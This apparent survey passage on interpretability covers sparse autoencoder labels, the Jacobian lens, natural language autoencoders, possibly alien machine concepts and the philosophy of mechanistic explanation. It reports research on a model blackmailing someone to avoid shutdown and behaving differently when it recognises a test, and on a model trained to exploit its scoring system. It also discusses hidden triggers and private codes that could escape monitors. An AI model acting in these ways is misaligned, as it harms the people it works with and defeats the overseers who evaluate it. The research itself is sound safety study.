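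The other 70% may still be meaningful. If a network has far more features than an autoencoder has latents, two autoencoders could each find a different selection of real features. They could also divide the same features differently, as with colours and shapes. But the result counts against treating any one autoencoder's list as the list of features the network uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are better seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space".

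Labels raise a similar problem, since their automated scores did not separate trained networks from random ones in the 2025 experiment mentioned earlier. Heap and colleagues ran it on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. According to Feldhus and Kopf, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions, and the score measured how well a description separated texts that activate a latent from texts that don't. This could happen because even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations. An autoencoder could therefore find a latent that responds to one particular word, and "the word 'river'" would be an accurate label for it even though the network had learned nothing about rivers. So a good score doesn't show that training put the labelled concept in the network.

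### Labels that fail on closer testing

Ronge and colleagues examined what happens when people rely on a latent's label. In the example in their 2026 paper's title, a "coffee" latent was also active on coffins. They expected such problems because a description written from a sample of active texts can miss odd behaviour elsewhere and make a latent look less dependent on context than it is. The training loss also doesn't limit how similar two latents can be, so an autoencoder can produce several that each look clear alone but are hard to tell apart together.

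They used public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B to test claims Anthropic had made about Claude 3 Sonnet, which outsiders can't inspect. Some of the problems could therefore come from those particular autoencoders. Still, the fragile steering they observed would matter to anyone hoping to control a model by turning a labelled latent up or down. They recommend focusing less on interpreting internal representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling a model's outputs.

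A label can also correctly describe when a component is active but misstate its importance, as with the neutrino model's latent for bright, clean events. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) notes the same problem in image classifiers and gives several reasons not to expect networks to use human concepts. Some training methods are designed to spread information over many neurons. A network can often solve a simple task with a shortcut that needs no abstract concept. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, a pressure networks don't face during training. This last reason is weaker for language models, which learn to predict text that people wrote to communicate.

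### What labelled latents can do

Some of these findings are compatible with what supporters of the method have said. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2023 that they did not believe their latents were completely monosemantic, and in 2024 they suggested treating automated labels as hypotheses. Supporters have also had successes that a correlation between latents and words would not explain. As Ronge and colleagues recount, many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages and in pictures. When the Anthropic team set a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum value and asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model's answer changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Turning up a latent for neutrality and impartiality reduced the model's score on a test of social bias.

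Labelled latents can also help explain a specific mistake. In one test, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a sum and rigged its calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Researchers traced effects between latents and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the calculator returned its result, and that outweighed another for numbers ending in 92. These two labels were enough for a person to see that the model had worked out the answer itself and used that.

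This sort of success requires good labels for the latents that matter in one case, not a complete list. Autoencoders may not be the best tool even for that, since they have done worse than simple linear probes in some comparisons, as Feldhus and Kopf note. But a probe needs someone to choose the concept in advance, so autoencoders keep an advantage when nobody knows what to look for.

### The Jacobian lens

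Two methods that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 put activations into words without training an autoencoder of this kind. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ it uses the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

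The fraction is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the residual stream at token $t$ on the final layer's stream at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The researchers averaged it over token positions and a thousand texts to get $J_\ell$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's last matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's description of the activation. Averaging over many texts matters because an activation might promote a word for reasons specific to one text.

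The lens's results can be easy to read. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven".

The method gives every token its own direction. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions can produce any activation. The researchers therefore defined the "J-space" as the activations that can be built from positive amounts of a few token directions, usually 25 at most. They chose this limit because, at a typical position in the middle layers, directions beyond about the 25th improved the fit no more than random ones would. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, which leaves at least 90% untranslated.

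At least some of the 90% of the activity outside the J-space can still be described in human concepts. The researchers also extracted activations for particular concepts by asking the model to talk about each one and subtracting the average for a hundred others. Only 6 to 7% of the variation in these activations was in the J-space, even though people had chosen and named every concept. When the researchers compared the J-space with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, the latents outside it were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, much of which can be described in grammatical terms.

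In one of their experiments, Claude read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict the word, it chose a suitable adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When asked what part of speech would come next in the same passage, "adjective" did appear. The model must have been using something about the grammar in both cases, but the lens picks up a property only when the model is ready to name it.

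The share of variation is also a poor guide to importance. In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped its choice for a different one in the activations. Swapping only the J-space part of the concept put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder, rescaled to the same size. Removing the strongest J-space directions across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions almost to zero, but barely affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. In its summary of the work, Anthropic says that the J-space "is not involved in most of what a language model does", such as producing fluent speech and correct grammar.

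For the concepts it does reach, the lens can meet the full test for human-usable content. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a well-known safety test in which a model can blackmail someone who plans to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the situation as a test. The researchers then removed the directions for these and similar words. As expected from the labels, the model called the situation a test in 3% of its answers instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

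The lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is a set of words that doesn't show how they relate to one another. In roughly the first third of the layers, the output is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain no such concepts or the lens fails to detect them. Even in later layers, the researchers can't make sense of some of the top words.

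### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of latents with ordinary prose. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. The two train together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, and the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

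$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so putting activations into language and reconstructing them lost 20 to 40% of the variation.

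This figure is hard to compare with the Jacobian lens's, although it looks much better. The lens's figure counts only what a weighted sum of a few word directions can capture. The reconstructor is a whole language model, so it can fill in what a description leaves out. Given a description of a text as a formal Korean chronicle, it can produce activations typical of such texts, including parts that reflect grammar or layout the description never mentions. Some of the 60 to 80% may therefore be activity that nobody has put into words.

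The two copies could also develop a private code, so that the descriptions carry information a human reader would not see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning. But the training objective does not require the text to be readable. The descriptions stay readable because the copies first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and because a further penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point. In early experiments without those summaries, some runs began producing garbled text while the score kept rising, so a high score alone is no evidence that a person could use the description.

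The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training did not make these less common. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, which a researcher can look up, whereas claims about the model's plans or suspicions are harder to check.

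One way to test such claims is to edit a description and convert it back into an activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in its description to a mouse and also changed related words such as "carrot". They then steered the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. This worked about half the time.

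Natural language autoencoders have also done better than sparse autoencoders at a practical task. The researchers asked AI agents to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known errors in the system scoring its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this underlying cause without seeing any of the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, although they revealed some individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. However, a natural language autoencoder for a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the underlying cause.

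Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model cannot put some of the information in its activations into words. A model with a hidden trigger, for example, might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods could detect it in the activations. They have not found that this limited their own investigations, but they are unsure whether their method would detect such information.

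## Could an unlabelled part carry a concept that humans lack?

When a method fails to put part of an activation into words, people may not have found the right words yet. Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that a language model represents and uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. An AI system could be more capable than any person, have goals that no person shares, or propose ideas that nobody had thought of, and people might still understand all of its concepts. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts don't count as xeno-representations. Nobody has seen a mermaid, but anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand the idea.

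To make the claim precise, Pierucci and colleagues define a set $M$ of all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. A subset, $H$, contains the ones that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, such as truthfulness or location. The xeno-representations are whatever is left:

$$X = M \setminus H$$

Human concepts that the model doesn't use are in none of these sets.

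Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples of members of $X$. In one, a single component is active for a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "A broken expectation" roughly describes all of these, but the model might be tracking something more exact that no human concept captures. Another example makes words that are far apart more likely to share a spelling feature. This would be odd for a model to track, but it seems to belong in $H$ because they say that people could describe it completely.

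### A missing word and a missing concept

Whether a distinction is in $X$ depends on which concepts are available to people, and that changes as people learn. Sometimes people have no word for a distinction they can already make. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers can see the difference without them. People can learn other distinctions with effort. A beginner can't see in an X-ray what a radiologist sees, but can learn to through years of examples and corrections. A distinction is not learnable if no amount of explanation, practice or equipment would let any person grasp it.

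Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that humans could not understand, however good the translation. Only these would permanently limit what people can understand about a network. People could come to understand other unfamiliar concepts through new words or training.

### Why searches mostly find human concepts

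Researchers have found many familiar concepts in language models and almost nothing else. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien life in such a large universe. Their answer is that researchers have mostly looked for human concepts. Probes, TCAV and methods for finding a model's personality traits all need someone to choose a concept first. Sparse autoencoders don't, but researchers commonly judge their latents by whether people can label them. If researchers set aside the latents they can't label, nearly everything they report will have a label.

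This argument weakens the evidence that xeno-representations are absent, but it is not evidence that they are present. It is also weaker against methods that measure what they leave out. At least some of the activity that the Jacobian lens can't translate concerns grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe in other ways. There is also good reason to expect familiar concepts, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and further training rewards behaviour that people prefer.

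That reason is weaker for systems that learn from something else. An electronic nose detects chemicals through the combined response of many gas sensors, and a network trained on its signals may rely on patterns that match no smell people can name. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which AI agents developed their own code for a shared task. The code worked almost perfectly, but people struggled to interpret it. In another experiment, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for completing the task. An unreadable code can still refer to familiar things, so these experiments are not examples of xeno-representations, but they suggest that agents trained to work with one another would be a good place to look for them.

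### Counting properties and descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model's internal states have more properties than anyone could describe. The state of a network at one point is a list of activations, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all the states it could be in. A property is any subset of $\mathcal{Z}$, and a state has the property if it belongs to that subset. The states whose first activation is above 2 share a property in this sense, but so do the states in any arbitrary collection.

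A description is a finite string of symbols, which can be in English, mathematics or computer code. We can put all such strings in one endless list, shortest first, with strings of equal length in alphabetical order. The properties they describe are therefore countable, meaning that we can list them as $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$.

If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, and no list can include all its properties. To see why, choose an endless sequence of different states, $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$, and build a new property $D$ as follows. Include $s_1$ if $P_1$ leaves it out, and leave it out if $P_1$ includes it. Do the same with $s_2$ and $P_2$, and so on:

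$$D = \{\, s_n : s_n \notin P_n \,\}$$

$D$ differs from every $P_n$ on the state $s_n$, so it is not in the list. This is the reasoning behind Cantor's theorem, and it means that some properties have no finite description.

Real computers store activations with finite precision, so the number of states is finite and someone could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the difficulty is then the length of the description. A single 16-bit activation has 65,536 possible values, so recording which of them have a given property takes 65,536 bits, or about eight kilobytes. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible properties can have a description more than ten bits shorter than that, because there are too few shorter strings. For thousands of activations together, the records would be too long to write out.

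The argument is valid, but it applies to anything with continuous states. For example, there are more sets of possible temperatures for a cup of tea than there are descriptions, but this doesn't show that the tea uses concepts humans lack.

A further problem is that a trained network is itself a finite description. Suppose its later layers respond one way to some states and another way to the rest. Anyone with access to the network can exactly describe the property that separates the two groups by writing down those layers' weights and the rules for using them, since computer code counts as a description. So no network running on a computer could respond to a property that has no finite description. People may still lack a description that is short and clear enough to understand, but counting can't settle whether one exists. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that it can. They say that whether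 trained models use any distinctions beyond human concepts is an empirical question.

### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose an opposing view, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system in a suitable class, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. People may take as long as they need and use notes, computers and good explanations. An explanation must be readable, and its length must grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network, since otherwise a complete list of the weights would count.

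Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle requires only that people could learn a network's concepts if they had the right explanation. People and machines don't have to start with the same concepts. Some researchers expect them to share concepts anyway, because large networks learn about the same world as people and may converge on the same ways of dividing it up. If so, the principle would follow. But networks could agree with one another and still differ from people, and the evidence that networks converge is mixed. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study that corrected for model size and found much weaker signs of overall convergence, although the models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours.

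Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw an analogy with computers, following the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds are similarly universal and can understand any other mind in the same class. But simulating something isn't the same as understanding it. A person with enough paper could work through every multiplication in Gemma and arrive at the next word without knowing why the model produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a record of these steps is typically not a good explanation. The analogy therefore needs a further argument that a mind able to follow any computation could also understand it.

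They present the principle as a conjecture and do not argue that it is true. They also leave the classes of intelligence undefined, so if people failed to understand some network, a supporter could always say that it belonged to a higher class. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the weak form, because researchers could hardly make progress if most of a model's concepts were incomprehensible. Researchers therefore have a reason to hope that the principle is true, but this argument is not evidence that it is.

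### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues still found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players didn't have.

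Schut and colleagues started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. The right choice in these positions probably depended on something AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search provided the line of play it chose and several it rejected. They then looked for a direction on which activations from the chosen line scored higher at every step than those from the rejected lines. They preferred directions that involved few activations. Where AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they looked for a direction with lower scores along the chosen line.

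This produced many candidate concepts, and the researchers discarded nearly all of them. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected positions that were good examples of it, and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves in some of them. If the weaker version then chose the right moves in the other positions, it had learned something general. It learned much more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then tested for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct each direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

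In the final experiment, four grandmasters each looked for the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in those positions, and then tried new positions that involved the same concepts. The share of their moves that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0 to 42% for the first player, 33 to 58% for the second, 25 to 42% for the third, and 38 to 44% for the fourth. Each round had only 12 puzzles, or 16 for the fourth player, so the players matched AlphaZero on five, three, two and one more puzzles, respectively.

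Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may also have varied in difficulty. All four players saw AlphaZero's lines, so nobody knows how much they would have improved by practising on other hard puzzles.

One grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles for one concept, then found it in two of the four new ones. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's plan was to move the bishop further, provoke a pawn move, and then retreat the bishop to that same square. The pawn move left a small weakness that allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but Schut and colleagues suggest that the planned sacrifice was new.

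A concept that involved playing for space while behind in material was harder to teach. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in another puzzle after it. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the work (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), says that these concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying. It describes one only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The grandmasters learned from examples, without names or definitions, which suggests that at least some of the best players in the world can learn such concepts with effort. But many of the concepts combine ideas that players already had, and the researchers kept only those that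 another network could learn. The experiment therefore can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn.

### New words for a model's concepts

Chess experts are used to learning from positions, so Schut and colleagues could manage without words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will generally need new words. If researchers call a component "sentiment", they may assume that the model's concept is the same as theirs, whereas a new word would remind them that it may differ. A word is also easier to use than a long description. It would be hard to get by without a word like "house", and short words are easier to combine. Hewitt and colleagues add that a new word lets people refer to a concept straight away, but that people still have to find out what it means.

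The researchers added a new word to a model's vocabulary and put it in prompts, pairing each prompt with one response they wanted and one they didn't. They then trained only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that the model uses for it, until the model favoured the wanted responses.

To capture a concept of the model's own, researchers had Gemma score several of its responses to each request, then trained a new word on the contrast between the best and worst. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for responses that were "extremely not" good. Gemma refused when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, which fits its scoring, since it often gave refusals its lowest marks. The word thus helped people learn something about what Gemma prefers, although the difference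 in scores was small.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain the new words they had learned. They trained one word for Gemma 3 4B on answers that were a single sentence long, then asked the model for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the word looks like a mistake. It also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this machine-only synonyms.

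They tested such explanations by replacing the new word in the prompt with the model's own account of it and measuring how much of the effect remained. For seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words themselves produced on average 92% of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83%, and the synonyms Gemma gave most often produced 25%.

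However, people had chosen all seven concepts, so these results don't reveal any that humans lack. "Lack" was an unexpected name for brevity, but anyone who has seen its effect can now label it. Another experiment came closer to a concept that humans lack, by training a word on answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. People can define this property, but they would struggle to recognise it by reading. The property appeared in 67% of answers with the trained word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A new word can therefore give people some control over a distinction that they can't easily detect.

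### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide an older example of distinctions that people can't detect. Changes too faint for a person to notice can switch a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog". Many researchers regarded these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, as evidence of flaws in the classifiers. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the changes exploit real patterns in images. These patterns, which they called non-robust features, help a classifier recognise ordinary pictures, but tiny changes can reverse them.

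In one experiment, researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an existing classifier would assign it to the next class on a list, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, every label was now wrong. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels. It was right about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. A classifier that had learned from the visible shapes would have been consistently wrong. The new one must therefore have relied on the faint changes, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary pictures.

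Later work disputed how widely this explanation applies. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one classifier, but a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures, so at least some adversarial examples are flaws in a particular classifier. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the patterns are useful mainly for networks trained to match pictures to labels. They were much less useful for networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. If so, the patterns may reveal more about one training method than about how machines represent the world.

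Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words, using adversarial examples to show that the gap between human and machine concepts won't close by itself as models improve. They expect such examples to persist and say that people won't be able to reason about them. But people can understand patterns they can't see. We can't see the ultraviolet markings on flowers, for example, but we can photograph them and explain how they guide bees. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features and tested their effects without being able to see them, though they couldn't say what any particular pattern depicts, if it depicts anything. To argue that people can't learn such a pattern, someone would have to try teaching it with many examples, as in the chess experiment, and with instruments that make it visible. Repeated failure would be evidence, but it wouldn't rule out a better explanation.

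## What do mechanistic and functional explanations each explain?

A researcher can know a good deal about a component without knowing what it stands for. A heart doesn't stand for anything, but biologists can explain how it beats and what it is for. The first explanation is mechanistic and the second is functional. Philosophers disagree about functional explanations because "what it is for" could mean what the heart does for the body now, or why animals have hearts. The same distinctions apply to the induction head, an attention head whose workings researchers understand unusually well.

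### How an induction head works

In 2021, Anthropic researchers described induction heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Suppose a news story mentions Senator Okafor in its first line, and the model later reaches the word "Senator" again. An induction head makes "Okafor" a more likely next word by, in effect, finding the earlier "Senator" and copying the word that followed it.

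All attention heads follow the same general procedure, which Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well $i$'s query matches $j$'s key:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

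Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and $d$ is the length of each list. The head adds up the tokens' values in these proportions, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at token $i$.

An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the token just before and copies it into the stream. The stream at "Okafor" therefore carries information about both "Okafor" and the token before it, "Senator". When "Senator" appears again, the induction head's query at that position matches the key at "Okafor", because the key reflects the preceding token. Most of the induction head's attention therefore goes to the position of "Okafor". The value there reflects "Okafor" itself, so the head's output raises the score of "Okafor".

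### Parts, activities and organisation

This is a mechanistic explanation in the sense of *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to finishing ones. When a signal passes between nerve cells, for example, the entities include cells, receptors and neurotransmitter molecules, and the activities include diffusing and binding. An explanation has a gap if it goes from one stage to the next without naming the activity that connects them.

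For the induction head, the entities are the previous-token head, the induction head itself, the stream and the final matrix, and the activities are matching, copying and adding. Their organisation also matters, because the induction head uses what the previous-token head wrote, so the previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer. This is why a transformer with a single layer of attention can't have an induction head of this kind.

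Saying that the model continues names because it predicts the next token or multiplies matrices would explain much less. Millière and Buckner call this the re-description fallacy.

Many other components are active on the same news story, so researchers need a way to decide which ones belong to the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes Carl Craver's test. A part belongs if it lies within the system, intervening on it changes the behaviour, and intervening on the behaviour changes what the part does. Removing the induction head should make "Okafor" less likely. In the other direction, changing "Senator" to "Judge" in the first line, so that there is no earlier pattern to continue, should make the head attend elsewhere.

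Craver offered this as a sufficient condition, and discussed parts that seem relevant but fail it. Two heads that do the same copying could be such parts, since removing either might change little. Critics objected that a normal test of causation requires changing the behaviour while holding the parts fixed, which is impossible because the behaviour consists of what the parts do. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded in 2021 by treating a component as a causal link between the system's input and its output. Researchers would then test whether the repeated word affects the head and whether the head affects the prediction. Many parts still pass this test, because changing one word in a text alters almost every later activation. Comparing two texts is more informative when they differ in little besides the repetition.

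### Two accounts of function

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes reverse engineering as dividing a network into components and then identifying the function of each. The second step depends on what counts as a function.

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) ties a part's function to a capacity of the system that contains it. An assembly line can build a product because each worker can do a simpler task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker may also whistle, but whistling isn't their function on the line because it doesn't help explain how the line builds the product. A part's ability counts as its function, relative to an analysis of one of the system's capacities, if the analysis correctly explains the capacity partly by citing that ability. For example, the heart's function is to pump, relative to an explanation of how blood carries food and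 oxygen around the body.

On this account, the induction head's function in an analysis of how the model continues repeated phrases is to find a matching place in the text and copy from it. This is close to the mechanistic explanation, and Machamer and colleagues define functions as roles in a mechanism. But a functional analysis can leave out how a part does its job, just as a symbol in a circuit diagram stands for any object with the right capacity. Another network might continue repeated phrases by recording the position of the last "Senator" and then attending one place further on. The later head in that network would have the same function in the analysis, though the mechanism would be different.

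Larry Wright proposed that a part's function explains why it is there. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines a part's function by its history. A heart's function is to pump because the pumping of earlier hearts helped spread the genes that produce hearts. Philosophers often group Millikan with Wright, but she says their analyses have nothing in common, since the "because" in Wright's analysis doesn't refer to past causes. Accounts like hers are now usually called selected-effect accounts.

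On a selected-effect account, the induction head's function is to copy if training built and kept it because it copies. Whenever a phrase recurred in the training text, slightly stronger copying would usually have improved the predictions, so training would have adjusted the weights to strengthen copying. This history can't be confirmed just by examining the finished head. In 2022, Anthropic researchers followed models through training and found that induction heads formed during a short early period in which the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The timing fits the selected-effect explanation, although something else could have caused both changes.

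Cummins's account of function therefore helps to explain how the model continues "Senator", while the selected-effect account explains why the model has such a head. Philosophers make the same distinction for ordinary events. A balloon expands because someone heated it, which is part of its history, and because the molecules inside now push harder on its skin.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that suits its goal. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level concerns the physical or software parts that carry out those steps.

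At the computational level, the induction head helps predict the next token by continuing earlier phrases, which makes sense because texts often repeat names and expressions. At the algorithmic level, the model marks each token with its predecessor, finds a match and copies it. The implementation level consists of particular weights and the chips that multiply them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know essentially everything about this level in formal terms, so the explanations they lack are at the other two.

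Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a description of a trained network at the algorithmic level is trivial until someone has interpreted the network. Before then, we can say only that its representations are lists of activations and its algorithm is the whole calculation from input to output. Davies and Khakzar divide interpretation into working out what the activations represent (semantic interpretation) and working out what operations the network performs on them (algorithmic interpretation).

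Cummins's functional analysis belongs mainly at the algorithmic level because it breaks a capacity into simpler ones that a flow chart could show. A mechanistic explanation usually connects these simpler capacities to the parts that carry them out. However, Williams and colleagues argue that no single level is the mechanistic one, because mechanisms contain other mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing can be a simple activity in an explanation of memory, but it can also be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels.

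The selected-effect account fits Marr's scheme less neatly. It is closest to the computational level, because both involve what makes continuing a phrase useful. But Marr's levels describe how a system works and why its computation suits the goal, while the selected-effect account also depends on how the system got its parts. If a programmer wrote an induction head by hand, its computational explanation would be the same as for a trained one.

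### Where representational content comes in

The mechanistic explanation of the induction head doesn't depend on what the words mean. Researchers identify these heads by giving a model a meaningless random sequence of tokens twice and checking whether the head attends to the right token and copies it. The explanation requires only that one list of numbers match another, though it might be reasonable to say that the stream at "Okafor" represents the preceding token.

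Cummins's account doesn't require content either, though the capacity we want to explain may involve it. The Anthropic researchers found that, in larger models, some heads that pass the copying test also connect words with their translations. We can explain how such a head works by describing which queries match which keys. But to explain how the model translates, we also have to say that the matched words have the same meaning.

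A component can also have a selected-effect function without having content. Hearts, for example, have a function but don't represent anything. Several theories of representation, like Shea's, explain content partly by what selection or learning favoured. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes one on which a toad's state can represent flies because toads with that state caught more of them. On such a theory, a component needs a function before it can represent anything, so there is nothing odd about a component that has a function but no content.

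### Does everything have a function?

Cummins's account seems to assign functions too readily, because every part of a network contributes to something. Each multiplication in an induction head, for example, adds a little to the heat that a data centre has to remove, but it would be odd to conclude that producing heat is one of the head's functions.

Cummins considered a similar case, in which the heart's beating explains the rhythm of the noise that blood vessels make. He argued that a functional analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind from it, and that much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. The heating analysis is therefore less interesting than the copying one, because many small amounts of heat simply add up to a large one, whereas no head can continue a phrase alone and the order of the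 steps matters. Cummins accepted that this is a difference of degree, so his account doesn't rule out trivial functions, but it gives researchers a reason to ignore them.

Millikan objects that a system can pass this test and still have no purpose. In the water cycle, clouds function as producers of rain, and a complex analysis could show how this keeps soil moist, but clouds aren't for anything. Millikan concludes that Cummins explains what it is to function *as* something, which differs from having a function. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants to know how a network works, but it matters more when something goes wrong.

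### When a component malfunctions

A diseased heart may be unable to pump, though pumping is still its function. On Cummins's account, a part must be able to perform its function, so a heart that can't pump doesn't have that function. Suppose further training damages the weights of an induction head so that it no longer copies. The head is defective on the selected-effect account, but on Cummins's it just has different capacities.

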